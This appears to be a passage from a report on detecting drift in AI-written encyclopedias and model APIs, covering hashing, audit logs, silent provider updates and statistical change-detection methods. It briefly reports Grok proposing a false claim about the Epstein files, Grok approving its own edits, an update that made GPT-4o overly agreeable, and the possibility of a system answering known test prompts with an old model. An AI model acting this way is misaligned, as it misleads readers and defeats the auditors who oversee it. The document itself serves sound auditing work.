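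Many web pages change slightly with every visit, so it makes sense to hash only the passage that supports a claim, as EA-Graph does with pieces of code.

An outside tester can record the question, the temperature and the model name that the provider reports. Matching hashes of these settings show that the tester asked in the same way both times, but not that the provider ran the same model.

### Why chatbot answers rarely match

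At temperature zero, the same question should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) using Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

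Two of those answers picked at random would have the same hash less than 8% of the time. So comparing the hash of one answer from before an update with the hash of one from after it would nearly always show a difference, even if the update had no effect.

The differences can be trivial. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. From the next token, 992 answers placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so those eight are less specific about his birthplace but don't contradict the others. If every answer had stopped at 102 tokens, all the hashes would have matched, which is a good reason to ask for short answers.

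The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can produce different text mainly because the server's batch size, the number of requests it handles together, varies. The software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding depends on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can put the other one ahead, and everything after it then builds on different text. A common earlier explanation was that the many parts of a graphics processor (GPU) work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. That isn't the main cause, since repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same numbers every time.

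All 1,000 answers were identical with software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds, about 61.5% longer, with the faster of two fixed-order versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version in SGLang, another program for running models. SGLang also lets users set a seed, a starting number for the random draws, so that answers can be repeated even at higher temperatures.

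*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that the number and type of GPUs, like batch size, can change a model's answers. The effect was largest in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows. Moving an unchanged model to new hardware could therefore change many hashes.

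Most outsiders can't control any of this on a commercial service. For chatbots, hashes are mainly useful for proving that nobody has edited a saved answer, and detecting drift still requires comparing the meaning of repeated answers.

### Near-duplicate hashes

Some hashing methods deliberately give similar values to similar texts. MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity, which is

words that appear in both texts / words that appear in at least one

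If a new version of the sentence "The dam was completed in 1936 and holds 40 million cubic metres" changes 1936 to 1963, the two versions share 11 of their 13 distinct words, a similarity of 0.85. The paraphrase "Finished in 1936, the dam stores 40 million cubic metres" makes the same claims as the original but shares only 8 of 14 distinct words with it, a similarity of 0.57. Any similarity threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would therefore also accept the wrong year.

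MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts without comparing them word by word. It applies a hash function to every word in each text and keeps only the smallest value. Each distinct word in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the values kept for the two texts match if that word appears in both. The probability of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 128 different hash functions and taking the fraction that match gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.03 in the example with the wrong year.

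SimHash reduces a text to a single fingerprint, often 64 bits long. It hashes each word to the same length, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to 1 if most of the word hashes have a 1 in that position. Replacing one word in a long text rarely changes the majority at a given position, so similar texts have fingerprints that differ in only a few bits.

Both methods compare words, not meanings. Real systems often compare groups of neighbouring words so that word order counts, but in this example, with groups of three words, the version with the wrong year still scores 0.54 and the faithful paraphrase only 0.13.

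Longer texts make the problem worse. If an article has 900 different words and a new version replaces one of them, the similarity is 899/901, or 0.998. With 128 hash functions, MinHash would give the two versions identical signatures about three times in four. Also comparing the lists of numbers that appear in each version's text is a crude but useful check, since it would catch the change from 1936 to 1963.

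Near-duplicate hashes are better suited to finding copied text or matching articles whose titles have changed. Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, used a plagiarism checker for a similar purpose and found that Grokipedia's article about Monday was a 96% match for Wikipedia's. But high overlap can hide an important addition. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist copied text from Wikipedia and added that her father had died in May 2021, citing a 2017 ranking of indie songs.

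### Hashing claim records

The dam sentence becomes easier to compare once the tester turns it into claim records, using the same fields as for the Velisk Dam:

| Subject and relation | Original | Year changed | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| dam, year of completion | 1936 | 1963 | 1936 |
| dam, reservoir capacity in m³ | 40000000 | 40000000 | 40000000 |

If the tester hashes each record separately, the paraphrase has the same two hashes as the original. The altered sentence shares only one of them, and the hash that differs belongs to the claim that changed.

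Comparing hashes works only if everyone writes the records in the same canonical form. The rules for that form have to give each subject a single identifier, because one article may use a dam's official name and another its nickname. They also have to treat "completed" and "finished" as the same relation and fix the units, date format and field order. The tester should publish the rules with a version number, since anyone who follows slightly different ones will get different hashes.

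Storing two hashes for each claim also helps. The first covers the subject, relation and date, and is used to find the same claim in another version. The second covers the value. If the first hash matches across versions but the second doesn't, the claim probably changed. Hedges need a separate field outside both hashes, so that adding "probably" to a claim doesn't look like a change to the fact.

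If 97% of a million claims have matching hashes, a language model has to compare only the remaining 30,000. But a person or program still has to extract the records, and many of the errors occur during extraction. If the extracting model writes "capacity" on one run and "volume" on the next, an unchanged claim will look new and add to the noise floor.

Exact matching also can't recognise claims that nearly agree. "1936" and "March 1936" are compatible but have different hashes, so mismatched claims still have to go through the implication test. Rounding would remove some false alarms, but it could also hide real changes. If the rules round capacity to the nearest million cubic metres, a fall from 40.4 to 39.6 million produces no mismatch to check.

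Replacing the extraction model can change thousands of hashes at once. The tester should therefore keep the original text of each version and run the new model on both before comparing them.

### Tracking a registry for 89 days

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) uses hashes to track the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI systems find and use outside tools. Each entry has a description of at most 100 characters. The study covers 120 saved states from 30 April to 28 July 2026, when the registry grew from 3,510 entries to 18,966.

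For every entry, Bharti computed the SHA-256 hash of the whole record in canonical form and another of the description alone. The table gives the share of entries whose hash changed at least once within each period, even if it later changed back:

| | 30 days | 60 days | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 11.9% | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| Description | 3.3% | 5.5% | 6.9% |

The 89-day figures are less certain because they cover only entries listed in the first days of the study, when the registry was much smaller. Still, an auditor who hashed only whole records would have received several alarms for every description that changed.

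The changes were also concentrated in a small share of the records. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, while about three quarters never changed. This makes it easy to overestimate how quickly a collection becomes outdated. On a typical day, 1.47% of the records changed. If the changes had fallen on random records each day, about 36% would have changed after 30 days, but only a third as many did because the same records kept changing. The same mistake is possible with an encyclopedia in which a few busy articles receive most of the edits.

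Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and going through the whole registry at regular intervals. In Bharti's test, rechecking only the 5% of entries that had changed most often would have caught about a fifth of the existing entries whose descriptions later changed. Only 5% of entries had any earlier change of description to go by.

Bharti also runs a commercial service that has a language model judge these descriptions and stores each verdict with a hash of the description. When Bharti compared the stored hashes with the current descriptions, 781 of 18,543 verdicts seemed to be about text that was no longer in the registry. But 34 of these were false alarms, because the service had removed surplus whitespace before hashing and the check had not. The safest remedy is for the service and the check to use the same normalisation code.

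That left 747 outdated verdicts, and only 13 of them had passed their expiry dates. Expiry dates like those Gilda and Gilda propose would have missed nearly all of the rest. About half of the 747 were already outdated when the service produced them, because it was using an old copy of the registry.

The registry rewrites its "publishedAt" field with every new version of an entry, although the field looks like the date on which the entry first appeared. All 225 entries that changed version between two saved states had a new date. Bharti's first analysis relied on this field, and its results were wrong even though they were plausible and consistent with one another. Testers should record for themselves when they first saw each version.

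The study also illustrates that a changed hash doesn't show the size of a change or the reason for it. Some descriptions state how many tools a server offers, and that number changed 265 times. The typical change was about 11%, but in 14 cases the number at least doubled. Someone comparing only the hashes couldn't tell the small changes from the large ones, or know whether an owner fixed a problem, renamed a product or tried to avoid the screening.

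These results come from one author, who sells a product in the field, and the current version of the paper corrects five claims from the earlier one. One correction nearly doubled the estimated number of descriptions needing a recheck each day, from about 20 to 38.7. The data behind the main results are public, but the data on the 18,543 verdicts aren't. The hashes also cover only what the registry displays. A server could change what its tools do without changing its description.

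### What a version history needs

Comparing two saved copies shows that something changed between them. To find out when it changed, who changed it and why, the tester needs a history. Each entry should contain

- the article and a running number
- the complete text after the change, or its hash and a lasting place to find it
- the time, and whose clock supplied it
- the person or model that made the change, with the model's version
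- the reason and the evidence

Deletions need entries in the version history too, or a deleted article looks as if it never existed. Corrections to the history should be new entries, so that the old ones stay readable.

An ordinary history gives little protection against an operator who edits it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

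*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ followed by entry *n*)

If the operator later alters entry 3, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The operator could recompute the whole chain, so the method works only if outsiders hold a copy of a recent hash. In the 1990s the company Surety began printing such a hash every week in the *New York Times*, where nobody could change it afterwards.

Checking one old entry in a long chain means recomputing every later hash, so a Merkle tree is quicker. Suppose an encyclopedia has four articles, A to D. The operator hashes each article, then hashes the values for A and B together and those for C and D together. Hashing these two results together gives one value called the root, which the operator publishes. To prove that article C belongs to the collection, the operator supplies the article, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can compute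 the root from these and compare it with the published one. For a million articles, a proof needs about 20 hashes.

The tree also speeds up the search for changes. If the roots of two versions differ, the tester compares each half of one tree with the same half of the other, skips any half that matches, and repeats this within any half that differs until only the changed articles are left.

Neither structure proves when an entry appeared, because the operator could write any date. A trusted timestamp comes from an independent service that receives a hash, adds the current time and signs the result. The service doesn't need the text, so testers could prove they chose their questions before an audit without showing them to the operator. The timestamp shows only that the text existed by that time, and the text may be much older.

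Certificate Transparency combines most of these methods in public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites. Each log's operator regularly signs and publishes its root. Anyone can request a proof that the current tree contains all the earlier entries in their original order. A dishonest operator could show different trees to different people, so observers also need to compare the roots they receive. The operator of an AI encyclopedia could publish a daily root in the same way.

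Such a log can prove that an entry existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since, but not that the entry is true. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), which presents an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that on 31 January 2026 Grok suggested adding to Elon Musk's Grokipedia article that the Epstein files had never mentioned him. Files released the day before had mentioned him several times. A hash chain would have preserved Grok's false suggestion unchanged.

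A log also can't show whether every change reached it. Wikimedia Diff's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reports that a faulty filter kept Wikidata changes from 16 to 19 November 2026 out of Wikipedia's Recent Changes and Watchlist pages, and that nobody can add them afterwards. If Wikipedia had protected those feeds with a hash chain, every hash would still have been correct and the sequence numbers would have shown no gap, because the missing changes never entered the chain. Finding such omissions requires comparing the log with independent copies of the content.

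### Web archives and identifiers that contain a hash

Web archives are the most accessible source of independent copies. The Memento protocol standardizes how they handle requests for old pages. The tester's software sends a page's address and a date to a service called a TimeGate, which returns the archived copy closest to that date. A TimeMap lists all of an archive's copies of the page, with their dates.

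Two archived copies with different text show that a page changed between their dates, but not on which day. Comparing copies can also miss a change that somebody made and reversed between captures. Obscure articles may have no archived copies. Archives often add a banner and rewrite the links when they display an old page, so the tester should hash the original capture instead of the displayed page.

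Publishers can also make their own claims easier to check. In 2014, Tobias Kuhn and Michel Dumontier proposed trusty URIs, which are identifiers, usually web addresses, that contain a hash of the content they refer to. A reader who follows a citation to one can hash the content and compare the result with the hash in the address. If they match, the reader has exactly what the author cited, even if the copy came from a different website.

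An identifier based on a hash of the content changes whenever the content does, so every correction needs a new one. Readers then need another way to find the latest version, such as a page that lists all versions. A matching hash also proves only that the content is the same, not that it is correct.

### Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's records

Wikipedia saves the full text of an article after every edit, along with the time, the editor's account and usually a short explanation. Readers can open any past version and compare it with another, except that administrators can hide individual versions and ordinary readers can't see the histories of deleted articles. The history isn't a hash chain, but the Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes copies of the database, and so many people hold them that it would be hard to alter the history unnoticed.

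Grokipedia had no comparable record at first. Tuquero reported in November 2025 that readers could not see what edits had been made. The site did store suggested edits, and *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* retrieved 13,116 of them through its programming interface, covering 27 October to 24 November. Each record has an author, a time, the suggested change and Grok's response.

Only 104 of those suggestions are dated between 4 and 13 November. According to the paper, this may be because xAI limited the feature to some users for a while, or because the system registered suggestions from those days late. In the second case, the recorded times would be wrong. The log alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

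The log later became public on the site. CJR reports that by February 2026 Grok was making more than three quarters of the suggestions, and that it accepted about two thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. The log includes reasons for decisions. For example, Grok rejected one of its own suggestions, about an interview that the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused, on the grounds that it would emphasise "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance".

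DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, compared the Tow Center's saved data with the live Grokipedia site and found that many edits had changed from accepted to rejected. They trace this to an apparent rewrite of the whole encyclopedia on 14 March. Each suggested edit refers to a particular passage, and where the rewrite had altered that passage, the system could no longer find it and marked the suggestion as rejected. The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week. Nine now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to contain the changes they had proposed.

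A tester who relied on the live log would have drawn the wrong conclusion about those nine edits. DiResta and Robertson could spot the problem only because the Tow Center had kept a copy. With a hash chain, anyone who had saved one recent hash could have detected changes to earlier entries, but they would still have needed the saved data to see the original contents. A better design would have left "approved" in place and added a new entry recording that the passage no longer existed.

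Reviews also stopped around 24 April. DiResta and Robertson examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decisions from the three months before their article appeared in August. 13,002 suggestions were still pending. The public feed of edits had disappeared earlier, sometime between 12 January and 5 March.

A log with no new entries doesn't prove that the articles stayed the same, since xAI could have changed them without recording it. DiResta and Robertson therefore compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and none of the article texts had changed. Pages with archived copies aren't a random sample, and even if they were, the 3/*n* rule would rule out only a rate of change above about 0.6%. But together with the lack of new log entries, the result is good evidence that the encyclopedia had largely stopped changing.

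Grokipedia's updates resumed in late September. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, a Turkish report that relays tests by The Verge, describes a live page on which many entries read "recheck all references and sources". Grok had checked the article on Barack Obama two days earlier and the one on Honolulu about seven months earlier. Such an entry records a check but doesn't show whether any claim changed. According to ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026), version 0.3 followed on 30 September, with the latest edits on the homepage and a redesigned page of live edits.

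In November, Grokipedia still showed less of its edit history than Wikipedia. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, writes that Grokipedia shows readers' edit requests and whether they succeeded, whereas Wikipedia shows every change. Adair also found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok".

Anyone who wants to measure drift in Grokipedia should therefore save their own copies of the articles. *Epistemic Substitution* saved 69 articles in November 2025 and again in September 2026, and found that the mix of sources they cited had shifted somewhat. The median Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two mixes are identical, was 0.101. Two captures ten months apart can't show when the shift happened, but the text appears to have been frozen from late April until late September, so most of the shift probably happened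 before late April, perhaps in the rewrite of 14 March.

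## Finding out whether the model behind the system has changed

A tester can hash a saved encyclopedia article but not the model that wrote it, because hashing the model requires the file containing its weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep those files on their own servers. Outsiders send questions through a website or an API (an interface for other programs) and receive text, plus any details the provider chooses to attach. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, but hashing the public file doesn't show that a hosting company is running that file.

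Testers therefore usually rely on the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a name doesn't work like a hash. A hash fits only one file, while a name such as GPT-4o leads to a service whose parts the provider can change at any time:

| Part of the service | Example of a change under the same name |
|---|---|
| Weights | the provider trains the model further or stores the weights at lower precision |
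| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | a new instruction about which sources to trust |
| Retrieval index (the pages available to search) | a page drops out or falls in the ranking |
| Routing | some questions go to a cheaper model |
| Safety filters | a stricter filter blocks some medical answers |
| Serving hardware and software | the model moves to other chips, which round numbers differently |

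In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

The same model name can also refer to different systems on the same day. Abraham and Bucknall note in *Silent Updates* (2026) that Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API doesn't have that filter. Testers should therefore record the provider as well as the model.

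### What providers disclose

A silent update is a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that the provider hasn't publicly tied to a named version and date. A new safety filter can be a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, rates how well nine providers disclose such changes. It has 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. The mean score was 16.4, or 44.4%, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere and AI21 could earn at most 35 points because the two chatbot questions didn't apply to them. Cohere earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did.

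| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documents names that stay fixed to one version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a full list of which dated version each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version in its safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider tie a served answer to the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |

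General model names are risky for a drift audit. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, so somebody who used it at the start and end of that period was comparing different models. A dated name is safer, but the tester still has to trust the provider that it refers to the same model. Chatbots are even harder to track, because none of the seven providers that run one disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using.

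One person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers again, so there is no measure of how closely two raters would agree. A low score means only that the scorer found no public evidence, not that the provider made hidden changes. None of the questions covers search, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an answer engine discloses changes to its index.

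OpenAI has offered something closer to a hash, a code called "system_fingerprint" that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each API answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 readings of this code across six model names between March and May 2026, always using the same prompt and settings. Even the most stable name, the dated version gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one made up 18.8% of its readings. Two of its readings picked at random would therefore match less than a fifth of the time.

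OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, so a new code doesn't show that the weights changed. The codes can still help identify which version a general model name points to. For example, "gpt-4o" returned 94% of the codes seen for gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which suggests that it pointed to that version. But OpenAI has marked the field containing the code as deprecated, and its newer API leaves it out.

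The hosting company Replicate labels every version of a model with a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served model is identical to the tested one. This check still seems to depend on Replicate running the version it names.

### Tracking log-probabilities

If providers don't announce changes, a tester can look for them in the model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the one-letter prompt "x" and a single-token answer. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is 0 for a token that is certain and about −0.69 for one with a 50% chance.

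Rounding makes these numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages:

1. Collect several replies from each of two periods, for example ten from each.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If a reply doesn't list a token, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result *S*.
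4. Run a permutation test on *S*, shuffling whole replies between the two periods.

Suppose one token's probability falls from 60% to 50% and another's rises from 30% to 40%. Their log-probabilities change by 0.18 and 0.29, so *S* is 0.235. A tester who could see only which token came out would need nearly 400 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the first token's fall.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open models, making 58 altered copies of each. They trained some copies a little further, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered copy gives a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

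| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer sampled answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the better AUC could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is very large. Log-probability tracking also detected much smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while one in 16 had to be deleted for the algebra test and half for Model Equality Testing.

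Going by the paper's token counts, the $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At that pace, it takes 20 hours to collect ten replies for each of the two periods. Sending ten new requests every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

### What the monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each of which is one model at one provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which seems to explain only part of the difference. The other three changes occurred at OpenAI, xAI and Azure. If the closed models were the ones at those three providers, open-weight endpoints changed about once a year and closed ones about once every four years. Hosts evidently do change how they run a model even when its weights are public.

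The researchers had no ground truth for any of these changes, so nobody knows how many were real. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

To limit false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, far more than in the example above. The monitoring could therefore have missed many of the small changes that the method caught in the benchmark. It flagged nothing at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which rules out only large shifts in the answer to "x".

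The method also works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach (23%) returned them.

### Detecting changes from the text alone

A newer method needs only the output tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find prompts, called border inputs, for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, if one token is clearly the most likely, the model returns it every time, and a small change to the model is unlikely to alter that. If two tokens are tied, tiny rounding differences determine which one is returned, so repeated requests produce both. A small change to the model can break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears.

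To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. The tester then sends each chosen prompt 50 times and records how often each token appears. In later checks, the tester sends five of these prompts three times each. Several prompts are necessary because an unchanged model evenly split between two tokens would still give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

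On altered copies of nine open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. The new method costs little more than making ten log-probability requests an hour, so it is a good choice for systems that don't return log-probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They tested only cheap endpoints, so the result may not hold for the most expensive models. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one under the old name. Together had announced the date and the new model, so the update was not silent, but detecting it shows that the method can catch a real replacement.

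### Proofs that need the provider's cooperation

Both methods give statistical evidence. A provider that recognized the test prompts could also answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly. If the public prompts showed no change but the secret ones did, the tester would have reason to suspect that the provider had adapted to the test.

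Proofs of inference offer stronger evidence, because the provider has to prove that a particular model produced the answer. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) mention two systems. zkLLM uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a provider ran a particular model without revealing its weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, each proof takes several minutes to produce, which is far too slow for a chatbot. TOPLOC needs much less computation and uses locality-sensitive hashing, the family of methods that includes MinHash and SimHash.

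Another option is to run the model in a protected area of the hardware. The hardware records the weights and settings at the start, and a key tied to that record signs every answer. If the provider changes either, the record changes too. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that this offers no protection if the provider controls the whole system that issues the records.

Outside testers can't use any of these methods without the provider's cooperation. The methods also verify only the components they cover. If a proof covers the weights but not the search index, an answer engine could pass every check even though its sources had changed.

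### From an alert to a test of the facts

An alert shows that something about the output changed, but the facts in it may be the same. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned the model's output into text. A move to new hardware or a new formatting instruction could also cause an alert without changing any claims.

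A factual answer can also change when the model hasn't. Suppose an answer engine gives 1966 as the year the Velisk Dam was completed and cites the water authority. The authority's page then drops out of the search index, and the engine starts citing a tourism site that gives 1964. The model hasn't changed, and its answer to "x" probably hasn't either, but the engine now gives the wrong year for the dam.

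Monitoring can also miss a change by testing the wrong part of the system. In 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot on X in three incidents. A tester watching xAI's API would probably have missed them, because API requests don't normally include the chatbot's system prompt. A fault may also affect only some requests. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If the bugs struck at random, a test of ten requests at that peak rate would have missed them about 17% of the time.

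An alert should therefore trigger a retest of the claims themselves:

1. Repeat the detection test with new replies to check that the change has lasted.
2. Ask the questions from the last audit again, with the same wording and settings, and save the pages that the system cites.
3. Compare the new answers with the saved ones and test whether the drift exceeds the noise floor.
4. For each claim that changed, check whether the fact or the evidence changed too.

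This works only with answers saved before the alert. If no claims changed, the tester can record the model change and the upper limit that the 3/*n* rule puts on the share of changed claims.

The tester can use the saved pages to help work out why an answer changed. In the dam example, the tester could paste the water authority's old page into the prompt and turn search off. If the answer is then 1966, the search results are the likely cause of the change. If the answer is still 1964, the model or its instructions may have changed as well.

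Because a changed index may not set off an alert, the tester should also repeat the claim test at regular intervals.

### How long an audit stays valid

The best evidence on how long an audit stays valid comes from a fairness study. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in a startup and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. The first audit, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the first audit.

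The fourth was the dated version gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Facchini gave it the same 5,400 prompts in both years and compared nine effects, such as the extra money for founders from elite universities. That premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations and was 0.38 five weeks later. The nine effects together differed significantly between the years (p = 0.005), although none did individually under the strictest test. The 2025 replies have no record of which model produced them, and the cause of the change is unknown. The result suggests that a dated name isn't enough to keep an old audit valid, but it comes from a single-author preprint about investment decisions and doesn't show that the model's factual claims drifted.

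Providers give limited warning when they replace a model. Facchini found that their stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months for generally available models but gave three in the cases Facchini could check. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, so a tester who watched only the answers might have missed the change.

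New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini argues that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, however recent the last one was. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full new evaluation after a large change in capabilities, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and disclosure by the provider of any change to components such as the system prompt, safety filters or search. Disclosure of search changes would be particularly useful for factual audits, because the detection methods can't detect them.

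Audit results still need a maximum age, because no trigger catches every change. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about an 81% chance of remaining unchanged for three months, 65% for six months and 42% for a year. At Fireworks, where the rate was 2.2 a year, the chance for three months is only 58%. False alarms make these estimates too low, and missed changes make them too high. The estimates also don't cover changes to the search index. A yearly audit is therefore probably too infrequent for most hosted systems, even if the provider announces no changes.

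## What studies of answers over time have found

Since 2023, researchers have asked language models the same questions over weeks or months, or across successive versions, and recorded how the answers changed. Such a study can show unjustified drift only if the questions are about facts that stayed the same and the researchers also measure how much the answers vary when the system hasn't changed. Few studies meet both conditions, and in several the researchers asked for opinions or predictions instead of facts.

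### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that on one task, saying whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that the model had become less capable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, although neither can distinguish primes from other numbers. They argued that GPT-4 had changed its usual answer rather than lost an ability.

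Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Accuracy fell from 84% for the March version, which could apparently tell the two apart fairly well, to 51% for the June version, about what guessing would give. The June version may still have had the ability, since it often skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for.

The distinction matters less for a drift audit, because a user who got "prime" in March and "not prime" in June received a different claim about an unchanged fact. The study also used repeated answers from the same version to measure how much answers vary without a version change. But a model has to work out whether a large number is prime, so the result is weak evidence about facts that it recalls from training.

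### Four months of election questions

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight had no access to the web: three Claude models, four GPT models and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Perplexity's model had search built in. The researchers made the other three by connecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google.

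The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" before the question. Adding 32 benchmark questions brought the total to 12,638 queries. They sent most of these daily and the rest weekly, always with the same wording. The queries cost about $33,000 in fees, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

The researchers sorted the questions by whether the answers should depend on events:

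| Type | Questions | Example | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 158 | the date of the election | a change in the system |
| Exogenous | 415 | which candidate voters trust on the economy | news or a change in the system |
| Baseline | 32 | benchmark questions in maths, medicine and trivia | a change that goes beyond election topics |

A model without search can't follow the news, so a lasting change in its answers points to the system even for exogenous questions.

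To measure change, Cen and colleagues calculated the embedding distance between each day's answer and the average of all the answers to that question. This method misses a single switch from one answer to another if it happens halfway through the study, around 17 September, because both answers are then equally far from the average and the graph stays flat. Comparing every answer with the first day's would reveal the switch.

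The graphs show sudden, lasting shifts on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, which the researchers call step changes. The October step affected only GPT-4o. It happened because the study used the general name "gpt-4o", which OpenAI switched from the May version of the model to the August version on 2 or 3 October. The researchers found no clear cause for the two September steps.

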